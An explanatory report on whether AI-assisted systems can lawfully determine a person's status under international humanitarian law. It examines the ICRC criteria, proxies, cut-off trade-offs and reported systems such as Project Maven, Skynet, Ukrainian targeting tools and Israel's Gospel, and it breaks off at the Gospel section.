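# Can a person's legal status in war be decided by a human-machine system without human assessment?

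## The question and the legal background

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or the law of war, sorts people in a war into categories and lets an army treat each category differently. An army may attack enemy fighters, but it may not attack civilians except while they take part in the fighting. Yordanova notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts* that this distinction can determine whether a person lives or dies. For most of the history of these rules, only people could do this sorting. Some armed forces now use software for part of the work, so it is not always clear that a person did it.

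The following case is invented, but it is fairly close to what journalists have reported from Gaza. Software goes through a city's phone records and scores each resident by how closely his pattern of contacts resembles that of known members of an armed group. One man scores above the cut-off, so his name goes on a list of fighters. An officer looks at the entry for a few seconds and approves it. That night an aircraft bombs the house where the man is sleeping.

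It is unclear who determined that the man was a fighter. The officer who approved the entry knew almost nothing about him and made no inquiry. The engineers who built the software had never heard of him, and whoever set the cut-off only chose a number. The software calculated how similar phone records were, and somebody had labelled high scores "fighter".

A *legally relevant characteristic* is a property on which a legal rule depends, such as being a civilian or posing a security threat that justifies detention. When someone acts on the conclusion that a person has such a characteristic, that conclusion is a *status determination*. The question is whether a State may lawfully act on a status determination that no human being has assessed.

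### Two readings of "without human assessment"

On a narrow reading, "without human assessment" means that no human judged the particular individual. People may have thought carefully about general questions, such as which signs identify a fighter and how many mistakes they would tolerate, and then left a machine to apply their conclusions. On a wider reading, it means that no human judged anything relevant, neither the individual nor the criteria used to classify that person.

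Pure examples of the wider kind are hard to find, since somebody always builds the system and switches it on. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that even a weapon that picks its own targets works from generalised decisions people made in advance. But people can make decisions about a system without judging anyone's legal status. For example, a team might train a model on an intelligence service's list of names and keep whatever features best predict who is on the list. The team would be making these choices for engineering reasons, and it might never ask whether the features relate to the legal test for attacking someone.

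Such features are *proxies*. They are measurable, like a pattern of phone contacts, and stand in for a legal characteristic that nobody can measure directly. The legal scholar Lewis (2022), in *On ‘Responsible AI’ in War*, observes that outsiders can hardly tell how armed forces construct proxies for characteristics such as direct participation in hostilities. The technology is opaque, and armed forces are secretive about it.

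If the law requires only that people set sound criteria, the man in the example may have had all the human assessment he was owed before his name came up. If it requires a person to make a judgement about him, whether he received one depends on what the officer did in those few seconds.

### Wars between States and wars with armed groups

The available categories depend on who is fighting. An international armed conflict is typically a war between States. A non-international armed conflict is fought between one or more States and organised armed groups, or between such groups. Under the definition of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which Yordanova quotes, violence involving armed groups counts as armed conflict only if it is protracted. Riots and isolated attacks remain a matter for ordinary law enforcement.

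The main treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which covers wars between States. Some States, including the United States and Israel, have never joined it, though many of its rules are also binding as customary international law.

The biggest practical difference between the two kinds of war is the evidence of who belongs to each side. Domestic law generally determines who belongs to a State's army, and soldiers wear uniforms. Armed groups publish no membership rolls, and membership may be informal, secret or based on family ties. An army fighting such a group has to infer membership from what people do, and software that finds patterns in behaviour looks most attractive for this task.

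### The status categories

**Combatant** is a legal category only in wars between States. Combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, apart from medical personnel and chaplains, and they have a right to fight. The enemy may attack them even when they are not fighting, and they become prisoners of war if captured.

A person can have one legal status for the purposes of attack and another after capture. Members of militias outside the regular army count as prisoners of war only if the militia meets four conditions: a responsible command, a distinctive sign recognisable at a distance, arms carried openly, and respect for the laws of war. Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, argues that a militia which fails these conditions still belongs to the armed forces for the purposes of attack if it is organised and fights for a State,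 because its members would otherwise gain the protection of civilians by hiding among them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation long associated with the Geneva Conventions, published this guidance after five expert meetings. The guidance is not legally binding, and the experts did not agree on all of it, but it is the usual starting point.

**Civilians** are defined by exclusion, so nobody has to do anything to qualify as one. In a war between States, they are everyone outside the armed forces, except inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader (a *levée en masse*). In a war with armed groups, they are everyone outside both the State's forces and the organised armed groups.

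**Direct participation in hostilities** is conduct by which a civilian loses protection from attack for as long as it lasts. The treaties never define it. Melzer proposes three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

- It must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects (*threshold of harm*).
- The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act forms an integral part (*direct causation*).
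- The person must have designed the act to support one side against another (*belligerent nexus*).

A villager who lays a mine on an enemy patrol's route meets all three criteria. A neighbour who sells him food does not, because the link to the harm is too remote. Preparing for the specific act counts as part of it, as do the journeys there and back. Once the villager has finished and returned home, he is again protected from attack as a civilian, although a court may still try him for what he did.

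Members of an organised armed group lose protection for longer. In the ICRC's view, only people with a *continuous combat function* count as members, meaning those whose function is to prepare, execute or command operations that amount to direct participation in hostilities. They may be attacked for as long as they keep that function, including on days when they do nothing. A group's fundraiser or propagandist remains a civilian on this view. The United States does not follow the ICRC here. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) compares the ICRC's guidance with the different approach in the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual. Anyone who builds software to find members of armed groups therefore has to choose a definition of membership, perhaps without realising that lawyers disagree about it.

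**Persons out of action**, or *hors de combat*, are those who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They are protected from attack only while they refrain from hostile acts and do not try to escape. Additional Protocol I protects anyone whom an attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of action. A person can gain this status within seconds, so a list drawn up last week may correctly include a man as a fighter but will not show that he was wounded this morning.

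An object is a **military objective** if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A building can become a military objective through its use and stop being one when that use ends.

The legal consequences run as follows.

| Category | Attack | Detention |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant | Lawful at any time, unless out of action | As a prisoner of war, with no need to show that he is personally dangerous |
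| Civilian | Unlawful | In a war between States, where security makes it necessary in that person's case |
| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | Lawful for the duration of the act | On security grounds or for trial; ordinarily not as a prisoner of war |
| Member of an organised armed group in a non-international conflict | Lawful while the combat function lasts, on the ICRC's view | No prisoner-of-war status; States dispute how far IHL itself supplies the ground for detention |
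| Person out of action | Unlawful | Lawful if his underlying status allows it |
| Military objective (object) | Lawful, subject to the other rules on attack | Not applicable |

The legal categories for the conduct of hostilities and for detention are not interchangeable. Melzer limits his guidance to the conduct of hostilities and warns against using it to settle detainees' status. A database with a single field marked "fighter" makes it easy to confuse the two sets of categories.

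### The basic rules on attack

Three rules determine how these categories affect an attack. *Distinction* requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions* require constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful.

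The status of the man in the example affects this calculation in two ways. If he is a fighter, distinction permits the attack, and the attacker does not have to weigh his death as a civilian loss. If he is a civilian wrongly listed as a fighter, he therefore becomes a target and his death is left out of the civilian losses. His family, asleep in the same house, are civilians whatever his status, and the attacker has to count them. According to Melzer, if doubt about the man's status persists, the attacker must presume that he is protected.

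### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapon systems

A *decision-support system* is software that gives human decision-makers information, scores or recommendations but does not itself apply force. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, write that such software can flag relevant information, forecast events such as troop movements, and recommend actions, which may include nominating targets. Similar tools have also been used in detention. Lewis cites reports that Israeli authorities filtered social-media data to anticipate attacks by Palestinians and made more than 200 arrests, though he says it is unclear whether the technology counts as AI.

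An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It compares its sensor data with a target profile that people programmed beforehand. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems are used at different stages of an operation. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate in the third phase. Decision-support systems can contribute to any phase, although Blanchard and Bruun regard their use in setting high-level goals as more aspiration than fact. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies someone can directly attack the wrong person, whereas a decision-support system's false entry causes harm only after a human accepts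 it and acts on it.

The question in this report concerns decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. The user of an autonomous weapon makes a legal assessment before activation, so nobody has to judge the individual whom the weapon then attacks, and the dispute is over whether the earlier, general judgement is enough. With decision support, an officer formally judges each individual, but that judgement may involve no real assessment. High tempo leaves little time to check the machine's output, and *automation bias*, the tendency to accept that output even when other available information contradicts it, makes people less inclined to use the time they have. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the operator can become a passive approver, at which point the decision-support system is a de facto autonomous weapon.

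The same weapon can fall on either side of the line depending on a setting. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator's decision.

For this reason it often makes more sense to examine the whole *socio-technical system*, meaning the people, procedures, data and machines that together produce a result. In the example, the system includes whoever labelled the known members of the group, whoever set the cut-off, the officer, and his orders about how quickly to work. A study of the software alone or the officer alone would miss most of what led to the bombing.

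### From autonomous weapons to decision support

The public debate began with weapons. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published a report in 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots followed in April 2013 to seek a pre-emptive ban. From 2014 States held talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose scope limited the talks to weapons. PILAC, a Harvard research programme on law and armed conflict, objected in 2016 that this left out the many other military uses of the same algorithms, such as guarding detainees. By 2022 Lewis saw a kind of deadlock in the Geneva talks, with governments unable to agree on whether existing law was adequate.

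Attention then widened to include decision support for target identification and detention operations, which papers for the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023) mention as more recent subjects. Reports about Israel's operations in Gaza and the war between Russia and Ukraine made decision support far more prominent, and by 2025 Blanchard and Bruun were asking whether it needed its own international process.

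As of January 2025, there was still no rule of international law that expressly concerned the use of AI in war, according to Lewis and Sweeney's *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (2025). The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* explains that international law is nevertheless "technologically neutral" and applies whatever tools a State uses. But the existing rules seem to have developed on the assumption that humans would decide whom to attack and whom to detain. Lewis and Sweeney derive from this assumption a legal requirement that they call cognitive agency. Much of the current dispute among lawyers is about whether it is a requirement or only a description of how wars used to work.

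## What it takes to determine a person's legal status

### Having a status and being found to have it

A person's legal status depends on facts about that person. A man becomes a soldier when he enlists, a civilian loses protection when she joins in the fighting, and a soldier is out of action once a wound leaves him unable to defend himself. If an officer approves a list that wrongly identifies a baker as a fighter, the baker is still a civilian.

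In targeting, a status determination is a belief that somebody acts on, and it can be reasonable but false. Even if the law excuses a reasonable mistake, the mistake does not change the victim's legal status.

The rule on persons out of action, Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, comes closest to an exception. Umbrello and Wood, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, stress that this protection holds even when the attacker fails to notice the person's condition, so an army gains nothing by not looking. But the wording limits the duty to what the attacker should have noticed. For example, a soldier lying unconscious inside a closed vehicle, where nobody outside could know about him, is out of action, but Article 41 does not forbid an attack on the vehicle.

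Some decisions, such as an internment order, do change a person's legal position. Guards gain the authority to hold the woman named in the order only when an official signs it, and they ordinarily keep that authority until somebody revokes the order. The order rests on a finding that she threatens security, which may be false even after the order is signed. But she is alive and can contest the finding, often before a tribunal or review board, whereas a man on a target list usually cannot contest his listing because he does not know about it.

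The distinction matters for software because a training label such as "fighter" records what some analyst once believed. A model that learns from such labels will reproduce the analysts' beliefs, including the false ones, and an error rate calculated from the same labels will not reveal those errors.

### Observation, inference and classification

Determining a person's legal status takes three steps, which people often treat as one. *Observation* establishes what a sensor or witness can detect, such as that one phone called another at a certain time. *Inference* uses those facts to establish others that nobody observed, such as that the phone's owner works with an armed group. Using a proxy is a form of inference. *Classification* is deciding whether all these facts satisfy the legal test.

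In the hypothetical case of the man with the suspicious phone records, the software observed his calls and inferred that he resembled known members of the group. Classifying him would have required asking what he did for the group and whether that gave him a continuous combat function, but nobody asked. Whoever attached the label "fighter" to high scores had already decided the legal question for every resident of the city.

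Classification is the step that most requires interpretation, because lawyers disagree about what words such as "direct" mean. Value judgements are needed earlier, when somebody decides how probable an inference must be before an army may kill based on it. That decision is partly about how many civilians may die by mistake. IHL limits this decision through its rule on cases of doubt, but it does not state a percentage. Selecting the data can also determine the result in advance. In phone records, a commander's cousin will look more like a fighter than a bomber who never uses a phone will.

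Lewis draws a similar distinction for detention, where he expects AI tools to help with factual determinations and with related evaluative decisions and normative judgements. Suppose a woman visited a house where fighters stored weapons. Her visit is a fact, how dangerous she is requires an evaluation, and whether that danger justifies detaining her is a normative judgement. A single "threat score" can represent all three, and the official who reads it may treat it as a fact.

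Breaking an obligation into tasks does not settle who may perform them. Lewis and Sweeney list the cognitive tasks involved in two obligations, one on proportionality and one on detaining civilians, and then ask States whether people may rely on AI for any of them.

### Soldiers, healthy and wounded

A soldier in uniform is the easiest case. A camera can detect the uniform, and a person wearing one usually belongs to the army. Classification is also easy, because members of a State's regular forces are not civilians, whatever job they do there. Medical personnel and chaplains are protected from attack, but a clerk who has never fired a gun is as lawful a target as a rifleman. However, the camera cannot establish that the man is still a soldier. He may be wearing an old army coat, and Melzer notes that someone who leaves active duty and returns to civilian life regains civilian protection.

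A wounded soldier's status is much harder to determine. A camera can show that he is lying still and a thermal sensor can show that his body is warm, but neither can show whether he can defend himself. He might be unconscious, hiding, or waiting for someone to come closer. Umbrello and Wood point out that the law protects a soldier knocked unconscious in the fighting but not one asleep in his barracks. The sensor readings for these two soldiers could be nearly identical.

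Umbrello and Wood also argue that whether someone is out of action depends on both sides' capabilities. They imagine a column of tanks in the desert that meets enemy infantry who have only rifles and cannot call for help. The infantry cannot harm the tanks or affect their mission, so on this view they are out of action, even though they are healthy and armed and have not surrendered. If the tanks are escorting foot soldiers, the same infantry count as in combat because they can kill those soldiers. Each autonomous weapon would then need its own standard, since fewer enemies would count as in combat against a robot that rifle fire cannot damage.

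This reading is broader than the usual one. Armies lawfully attack many soldiers who cannot fight back, such as troops on a train far behind the front, and Umbrello and Wood admit that they have no direct answer to this objection. But a programmer has a problem even without accepting their view of the tanks, because the sleeping soldier and the unconscious one can look the same in an image and still call for opposite legal conclusions.

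### The driver, the accountant and the farmer

The ICRC sets out three criteria for deciding whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities: threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus. Melzer explains them in more detail than the short definitions do.

The threshold of harm applies to the harm that someone could reasonably expect from an act, whether or not that harm occurs. Any harm to military operations is generally enough, however small, and it need not involve violence. For example, tapping the enemy high command's telephones meets the threshold, but refusing to act as an informer does not.

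Direct causation requires the harm to follow in "one causal step" from the act or from the operation the act is part of. It does not matter whether the harm could have happened without the act. People who supply food to an army do not take a direct part in hostilities, even though the army cannot fight without it. One of several lookouts at an ambush does take a direct part, even if the ambush would have succeeded without him.

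Belligerent nexus concerns the purpose of the act itself, and generally not the person's state of mind. Almost all the experts the ICRC consulted agreed that soldiers cannot reliably work out a civilian's private motives when making a split-second decision.

According to Melzer, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front almost certainly takes a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives the same ammunition from a factory to a port does not. The truck is a military objective on both journeys, so the enemy may attack it, but on the way to the port the attacker must count the driver's probable death as harm to a civilian.

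A drone can follow the truck, and intelligence may reveal the load, but the driver's status depends on the connection between his delivery and a particular operation, which a sensor cannot observe directly. Melzer treats closeness in time or space as only an indication, so distance from the front is not enough to decide the driver's status, although software can measure it easily. A person steering an armed drone from another continent causes harm directly, while a cook delivering soup to a trench does not. Neither example settles how an officer should classify, for instance, a driver making a delivery to a depot from which troops will collect ammunition tomorrow, and better surveillance would not settle it either.

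An armed group's accountant would probably score very highly in the invented phone-record system because he talks to commanders every day. Software can establish these contacts and perhaps the payments. But Melzer determines membership by a person's function, so the accountant, like a fundraiser, remains a civilian unless his work also includes direct participation in hostilities. Melzer rejects abstract affiliation and family ties as criteria because they invite error and abuse. A pattern of contacts is good evidence of affiliation, but the ICRC's test does not use affiliation as a criterion.

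A farmer with a rifle could be guarding his sheep, protecting his family from robbers or keeping watch for an armed group. A camera can identify the rifle, and perhaps its model, but cannot establish why he is carrying it. Even if he fires, the question remains open, because under the ICRC's interpretation, a civilian's use of necessary and proportionate force against an unlawful attack lacks belligerent nexus.

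Long surveillance can help determine a person's status. Melzer accepts that "conclusive behaviour" may reveal a continuous combat function, for example when someone repeatedly takes part in hostilities for a group in circumstances that point to a lasting role. If cameras recorded the farmer carrying his rifle to four ambushes, that would be better evidence than a passing patrol would have. The recordings would show what he did, whereas a score calculated from his age, location and weapon would show only that he resembles people who did such things.

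### Objections to the ICRC's test

All of this assumes that the ICRC's criteria are right, and many people dispute them. Some of the ICRC's own experts worried that the criterion of harm to "military operations or military capacity" was so vague that armies might read it as permission to kill civilians without military need. The experts also disagreed about civilians who voluntarily shield a target with their bodies, and about people who build improvised bombs for armed groups. Melzer likens assembling a bomb in a workshop to other weapons production, so the bomb-maker ordinarily keeps his protection from attack, unlike the person who plants the bomb. But some experts thought building the bomb could be a preparatory step in a specific attack.

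Critics often complain that continuous combat function treats the two sides unequally, because a State's uniformed accountant may be killed at his desk while an armed group's accountant may not. The ICRC's reason for the narrower test is that armed groups have nothing comparable to the uniformed accountant's enlistment, and a wider test would include political and humanitarian workers who merely support the same cause. Still, a State that defined membership by a person's place in the group's organisation could use the same data to classify the group's accountant as a lawful target.

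The US Department of Defense manual, which Krebsbach contrasts with the ICRC's guidance, uses a test based on the totality of the circumstances. This test is only superficially closer to machine learning than three cumulative criteria are, in that a model also combines many features into one result. A lawyer who considers all the circumstances can decide that an unusual fact outweighs everything else, whereas a model weighs only the features its designers recorded, and does so according to patterns in past cases.

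In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court held that a civilian who joins a terrorist organisation and commits a chain of hostile acts, with short rests between them, loses protection from attack for the whole chain, including the rests, because each rest is preparation for the next act. For a full-time fighter, the result is much the same as under the ICRC's test, although the court still called him a civilian.

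Melzer objects to extending loss of protection in this way to civilians who take part repeatedly. He argues that attackers could not, in practice, reliably tell whether a civilian who is doing nothing hostile now has fought persistently in the past and intends to do so again. This objection is partly about evidence, so technology could weaken it. A State with years of recorded surveillance may know a lot about what a man has done, but it knows much less about what he intends. A model that predicts his next act from other people's behaviour does not establish his intent.

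If the builders of a system do not deliberately choose one of these positions, they will by default train it on whatever definition the analysts had in mind when labeling the data.

### Writing the legal tests for a machine

Some lawyers think that this need to choose could improve the law. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, observes that many targeting rules are open-textured and leave a "reasonable commander" considerable discretion. AI requires clearer parameters, so its users have to turn qualitative judgements into quantities, and Vestner expects the law to become more objective as a result. This view has some merit, because a programmer cannot write "direct" into a system without specifying what counts as direct. Once she has done so, other people can examine the specification and apply it consistently.

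A published attempt shows what such a specification involves. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, sketched a targeting system with two parts. A "cognitive" part, which could use neural networks, lists the available attacks, predicts their results and scores them. A "reasoning" part then applies explicit legal tests to the scores. For proportionality, the test is

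IH / MA ≤ p

where IH is the expected incidental harm to civilians, MA is the expected military advantage, and p is the point beyond which harm becomes excessive. An attack that passes is "legal" in this respect, and one that fails is "illegal".

The test assumes that harm and advantage are numbers. To obtain them, Kwik and his co-authors propose having people score the possible results of attacks, for instance by how far each result serves military advantage or spares civilian life, and then training a model to predict the scores. They give no value for p, which is what lawyers argue about. They defend the use of opaque methods for scoring by arguing that IHL does not prescribe how a commander should assess advantage and harm. But a commander's assessment must still be reasonable, and he can explain why he thought a bridge was worth the risk, whereas a neural network gives a score without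 such an explanation.

The formula that Kwik and colleagues use to minimise harm to civilians selects the attack with the lowest ratio of expected harm to advantage. Suppose one attack has an expected harm of 2 and an advantage of 4, and another has an expected harm of 6 and an advantage of 15. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.4, so the formula selects the second attack, which is expected to do three times as much harm to civilians. Kwik and colleagues reason that commanders need not sacrifice too much advantage to spare civilians, which is a defensible view of what is feasible. But it is an interpretation of the duty to minimise harm, and a user of the finished system would see only that the attack had passed the minimisation test.

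The design hardly addresses legal status. Its listed tests cover weapons treaties, the commander's goals, proportionality, minimisation and the choice between similar targets, but none checks whether a person is a civilian. Kwik and colleagues concede that distinguishing combatants from civilians may remain very difficult, though they expect easier tasks, such as telling military from civilian aircraft, to become feasible soon.

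The omission affects everything else, because both numbers in the proportionality test depend on status. Suppose a strike would hit a house where a supposed fighter is sleeping beside three relatives, and the advantage of killing him is 4, the harm to the relatives is 3 and p is 1. The ratio is 0.75, so the strike passes the test. If the man is in fact the group's accountant, and so a civilian on the ICRC's view, the attack is unlawful before proportionality arises. The system would still calculate 0.75, because its inputs would be the same.

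Kwik and colleagues set out only to show that such a system is possible from a programming perspective, and they make no claims about how to build one. Separating the scoring from the legal tests also has the advantage of letting a lawyer see which rules the system applies. But most of the legal disagreement about a person's status would arise in the scoring, which nobody can easily inspect.

### When a proxy replaces the legal test

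The main reply to formalisation is that a precise parameter may replace the legal test with a different one rather than make it more precise. For example, engineers might encode direct participation by drivers as "carrying ammunition within five kilometres of the front". This might give the right answer most of the time, but it would classify a civilian driving ammunition from a factory to a port as a fighter if his route passed near the fighting. After some months, the staff would probably check only the distance and stop asking about direct causation, without anyone having decided to drop that question.

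Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, raises a related concern about the logic of quantification in proportionality assessments. She emphasises that attackers must exhaust the duties of constant care and precaution before and during the assessment. A system that goes straight to comparing scores could skip those duties.

Legislators often replace a vague standard with a number, as they do with speed limits. They have the authority to change the law, so drivers have no cause to complain that the number is only a proxy for safe driving. IHL has no legislature, and States make it through treaties and through practice that they regard as legally binding. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, warns that new terms can shift legal obligations without the States' agreement. An earlier example cited there is "signature strikes",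 a term from the drone campaigns for attacks on people whose identity is unknown but whose behaviour fits a pattern. Kgomosotho is writing about vocabulary, but the argument applies at least as well to a system's parameters, which States would find harder to contest because they may never see them. If Vestner is right that AI will make the law more objective, the law's new content could come from engineers and the armed forces that employ them.

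Proxies may still be lawful. Soldiers have always relied on them, often crudely, as when they treat any young man near an ambush as a fighter. Melzer accepts whatever reasonably reliable information is practically available, even without direct proof of a person's function, provided that the army's criteria can reliably separate fighters from civilians. A well-chosen pattern in surveillance data might meet that standard better than a frightened soldier's guess.

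Checking whether a proxy tracks the legal definition requires knowing what the proxy is, and parties to armed conflicts rarely disclose this. Lewis finds that at most they repeat in general terms that their personnel strictly respect the rules. He calls this mixture of technical opacity and military secrecy a "double black box". A government could therefore endorse the ICRC's definition of membership in public while its software searched for people who had phoned a relative under suspicion, and outsiders could not tell. Secrecy about the exact features is understandable, since an enemy who knew them would change their habits, but it is harder to see why a State could not publish the legal definition that its proxies are supposed to track.

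## How people and machines together produce a status

Militaries keep most of the choices inside real systems secret, so an invented system is easier to begin with. Suppose 500,000 adults live in a region and 25,000 of them belong to an armed group. The army fighting the group does not know who the members are and can only estimate how many there are. It commissions software to identify them.

### From surveillance to a score

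An intelligence chief chooses to collect phone records, camera footage and payments. A woman without a phone hardly appears in this data. Three brothers who share a phone appear as one man with many contacts.

Engineers then choose *features*, the measurements that the software will compare across residents. These might include how often a resident calls known members, changes phones or changes address. In a quiet year, a man who changes his phone and address every month may be hiding. Once bombing has driven half the region from its homes, the same features will mostly pick out displaced people, even though the software hasn't changed.

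The software also needs examples to learn from, so analysts supply the names of 2,500 people whom they regard as confirmed members. Any legal definition of membership enters the system through their choice of names. If they copy the names from the group's payroll, the examples will include the accountant and the cook, who are ordinarily civilians in the ICRC's view, and the software will then look for people who resemble them.

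Nobody supplies a list of confirmed civilians, because armies rarely have a reason to compile one. A few people are labelled "member", and everyone else, including most of the real members, is unlabelled. Computer scientists call this *positive-unlabelled learning*. During training, the software adjusts the weight of each feature until the labelled people tend to score higher than the rest. The engineers decide how heavily to penalise a missed member compared with a false alarm.

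Training of this kind estimates how likely someone with certain features is to be on the analysts' list, which is not the same as how likely he is to be a member. One standard way of getting from the first probability to the second uses the relation

P(labelled) = c × P(member)

where both probabilities are for people with the same features, and c is the share of all members whom the analysts have labelled. In the example, c is 2,500 / 25,000, or 0.1, so a resident with a 4% probability of being labelled has a 40% probability of being a member. But the army has to guess c, because it does not know how many members there are. If it believes the group has only 12,500 members, it will set c at 0.2 and put the same resident's probability at 20%.

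The relation also assumes that the labelled members are a fair sample of all members, which is probably false. The members analysts already know about tend to be the careless ones who talked on the phone, so software trained on them will be best at finding other people who talk on the phone.

Finally, the engineers convert the result into a score from 1 to 100. A score of 80 may mean only that the person ranks above most of his neighbours, not that he is 80% likely to be a member.

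### Where to put the cut-off

Someone now has to decide which scores count as "fighter", and in the example a colonel does. At her cut-off, the software correctly flags 90% of the 25,000 members (22,500 people) and wrongly flags 3% of the other 475,000 people (14,250). The list therefore has 36,750 names, and about 61% of the people on it are members.

Even a 3% error rate produces this many wrong flags because non-members outnumber members by 19 to 1. If the region had only 5,000 members and both rates stayed the same, the software would flag 4,500 members and 14,850 non-members, and only about 23% of the flags would be right. An army that tests its software in the group's stronghold could therefore greatly overestimate the share of flags that will be right in a town where the group is weak.

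The colonel can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The rates below for the strict and loose cut-offs are also invented.

| Cut-off | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Members missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15,000 (60%) | 2,375 (0.5%) | 10,000 | 86% |
| Middle | 22,500 (90%) | 14,250 (3%) | 2,500 | 61% |
| Loose | 24,250 (97%) | 47,500 (10%) | 750 | 34% |

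Loosening the cut-off has a worse effect than the last column shows. When the colonel goes from the middle setting to the loose one, the list gains 35,000 names, but only 1,750 of them belong to members, so 95% of the added names are mistakes.

No setting avoids both errors, and better engineering would reduce them without removing the need to choose between them. How many non-members the army should expose to attack in order to find one more member is not a technical question. Yet the colonel may never see the question in this form. If the software's menu offers her "high", "medium" and "low" sensitivity, she may choose "high" because she wants the software to work well. Whether a score could justify an attack at all depends on the duty to verify targets.

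### From a list to an attack

A list contains less information than the scores used to make it. A man just above the cut-off and a man with the maximum score both appear as "fighter", unless the designer chose to display the scores and the reasons for them.

The army next has to choose how much time to spend on each name. If checking one person properly takes an hour, a hundred analysts working eight hours a day will need about 46 days to get through 36,750 names. At twenty seconds a name, they will finish in just over two hours. Whether so short a check legally counts as an assessment is a separate question. Its practical effect depends on what the analysts look for. Suppose all the members are men, 2,000 of the people wrongly flagged are women, and the analysts check only that each person is male. They will remove those 2,000 names but leave the other 12,250 mistakes, raising the share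 of correct entries from 61% to about 65%.

A commander then approves attacks on people from the list, and the aircrew receive only a location. The commander has to consider the expected harm to civilians and the choice of weapon, and she may reasonably assume that the analysts have determined each person's status. The analysts may have assumed that the software determined it, and the engineers may have assumed that the original 2,500 names were correct.

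The army can also make a mistake when it locates the man. If it tracks him by his phone, he may have given the phone to his brother. Suppose tracking finds the right person nine times out of ten, its errors are independent of the earlier ones, and the army attacks everyone on the original list. Then only about 55% of its attacks will be aimed at a member.

After the attack, the army may record the dead man as a fighter because he was on the list. Counting him as a fighter makes the list look more accurate. If the army then uses its records to train the next version of the software, his record becomes a confirmed example of a fighter.

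### Project Maven

Some real systems cover only a small part of this chain. Project Maven, the best-known American one, began as a way of watching video. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) reviewed public reports up to September 2024 but could not verify them independently. They report that the US Department of Defense set up Maven in April 2017 because it had far more drone footage from the Middle East than its analysts could watch. Thousands of people labelled data for the system, and by the end of the year it was supporting operations against the Islamic State. Google took part but did not renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018.

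Maven later added other sources, such as satellite images, infrared sensors and location tags. Its interface puts yellow boxes around potential targets, such as ships or military bases, and blue boxes around no-strike zones. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that American forces had relied on Maven for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. She said it had helped them find potential targets, that people had double-checked its recommendations, and that it had not made the decisions to strike.

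Frank Whitworth, the director of the agency that helps run Maven, has claimed that its models match or exceed human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Even if he is right, his claim is only about observing objects, which is the easier part of determining a person's status.

Skynet, an older American programme run by the National Security Agency, was much closer to the invented example. It reportedly took records from Pakistan's mobile phone network and scored people by how closely their travel and contacts resembled those of couriers for terrorist organisations. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the scores informed drone strikes among other operations, although they were probably only one part of the process of identifying targets. A courier is also a doubtful model for a fighter, because someone who carries messages may or may not have a continuous combat function,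 depending on what the messages are for.

Little public information is available about newer American systems. In March 2024, the US Army agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $178 million for prototypes of TITAN, a truck-mounted system that supplies intelligence for targeting. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) says that two of these vehicles have been delivered, but that little is known about exactly what they do.

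### Ukraine

Several Ukrainian systems shorten the time between seeing an enemy and firing at him. Volunteers developed one of them, Kropyva, in 2014. Scouts enter a target's coordinates on a tablet, and the system sends the coordinates to the nearest artillery battery. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite a report that 90–95% of Ukrainian gunners use Kropyva. Another system, Griselda, gathers information from satellites, drones, social networks and hacked databases. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote in 2023 that its users receive information 28 seconds after it appears in the system.

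It is often unclear whether such systems use AI. Some experts describe GIS Arta, which shares enemy locations in a similar way, as traditional software. Palantir's role is also hard to measure. Its chief executive, Alexander Karp, said in 2023 that the company's software was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, but he has a commercial interest in saying so.

These systems mostly help to locate an enemy whose status is not much in doubt, because Ukraine is fighting a State whose soldiers wear uniforms. With Kropyva, the scout usually decides that the people he sees are Russian troops, and he does so before he types anything. The gunners then rely on a set of coordinates, which will look the same even if the troops surrender in the meantime. Even less is publicly known about Russian systems. State media describe one called Acacia-M, which sends commanders live data on enemy positions,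 but Russian military commentators debate whether their army can use such systems efficiently.

### Gospel

The most detailed public dispute about software and legal status concerns two tools, Habsora ("the Gospel" in Hebrew) and Lavender. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) confirms that it uses both in Gaza but disputes much of what journalists have reported about them.

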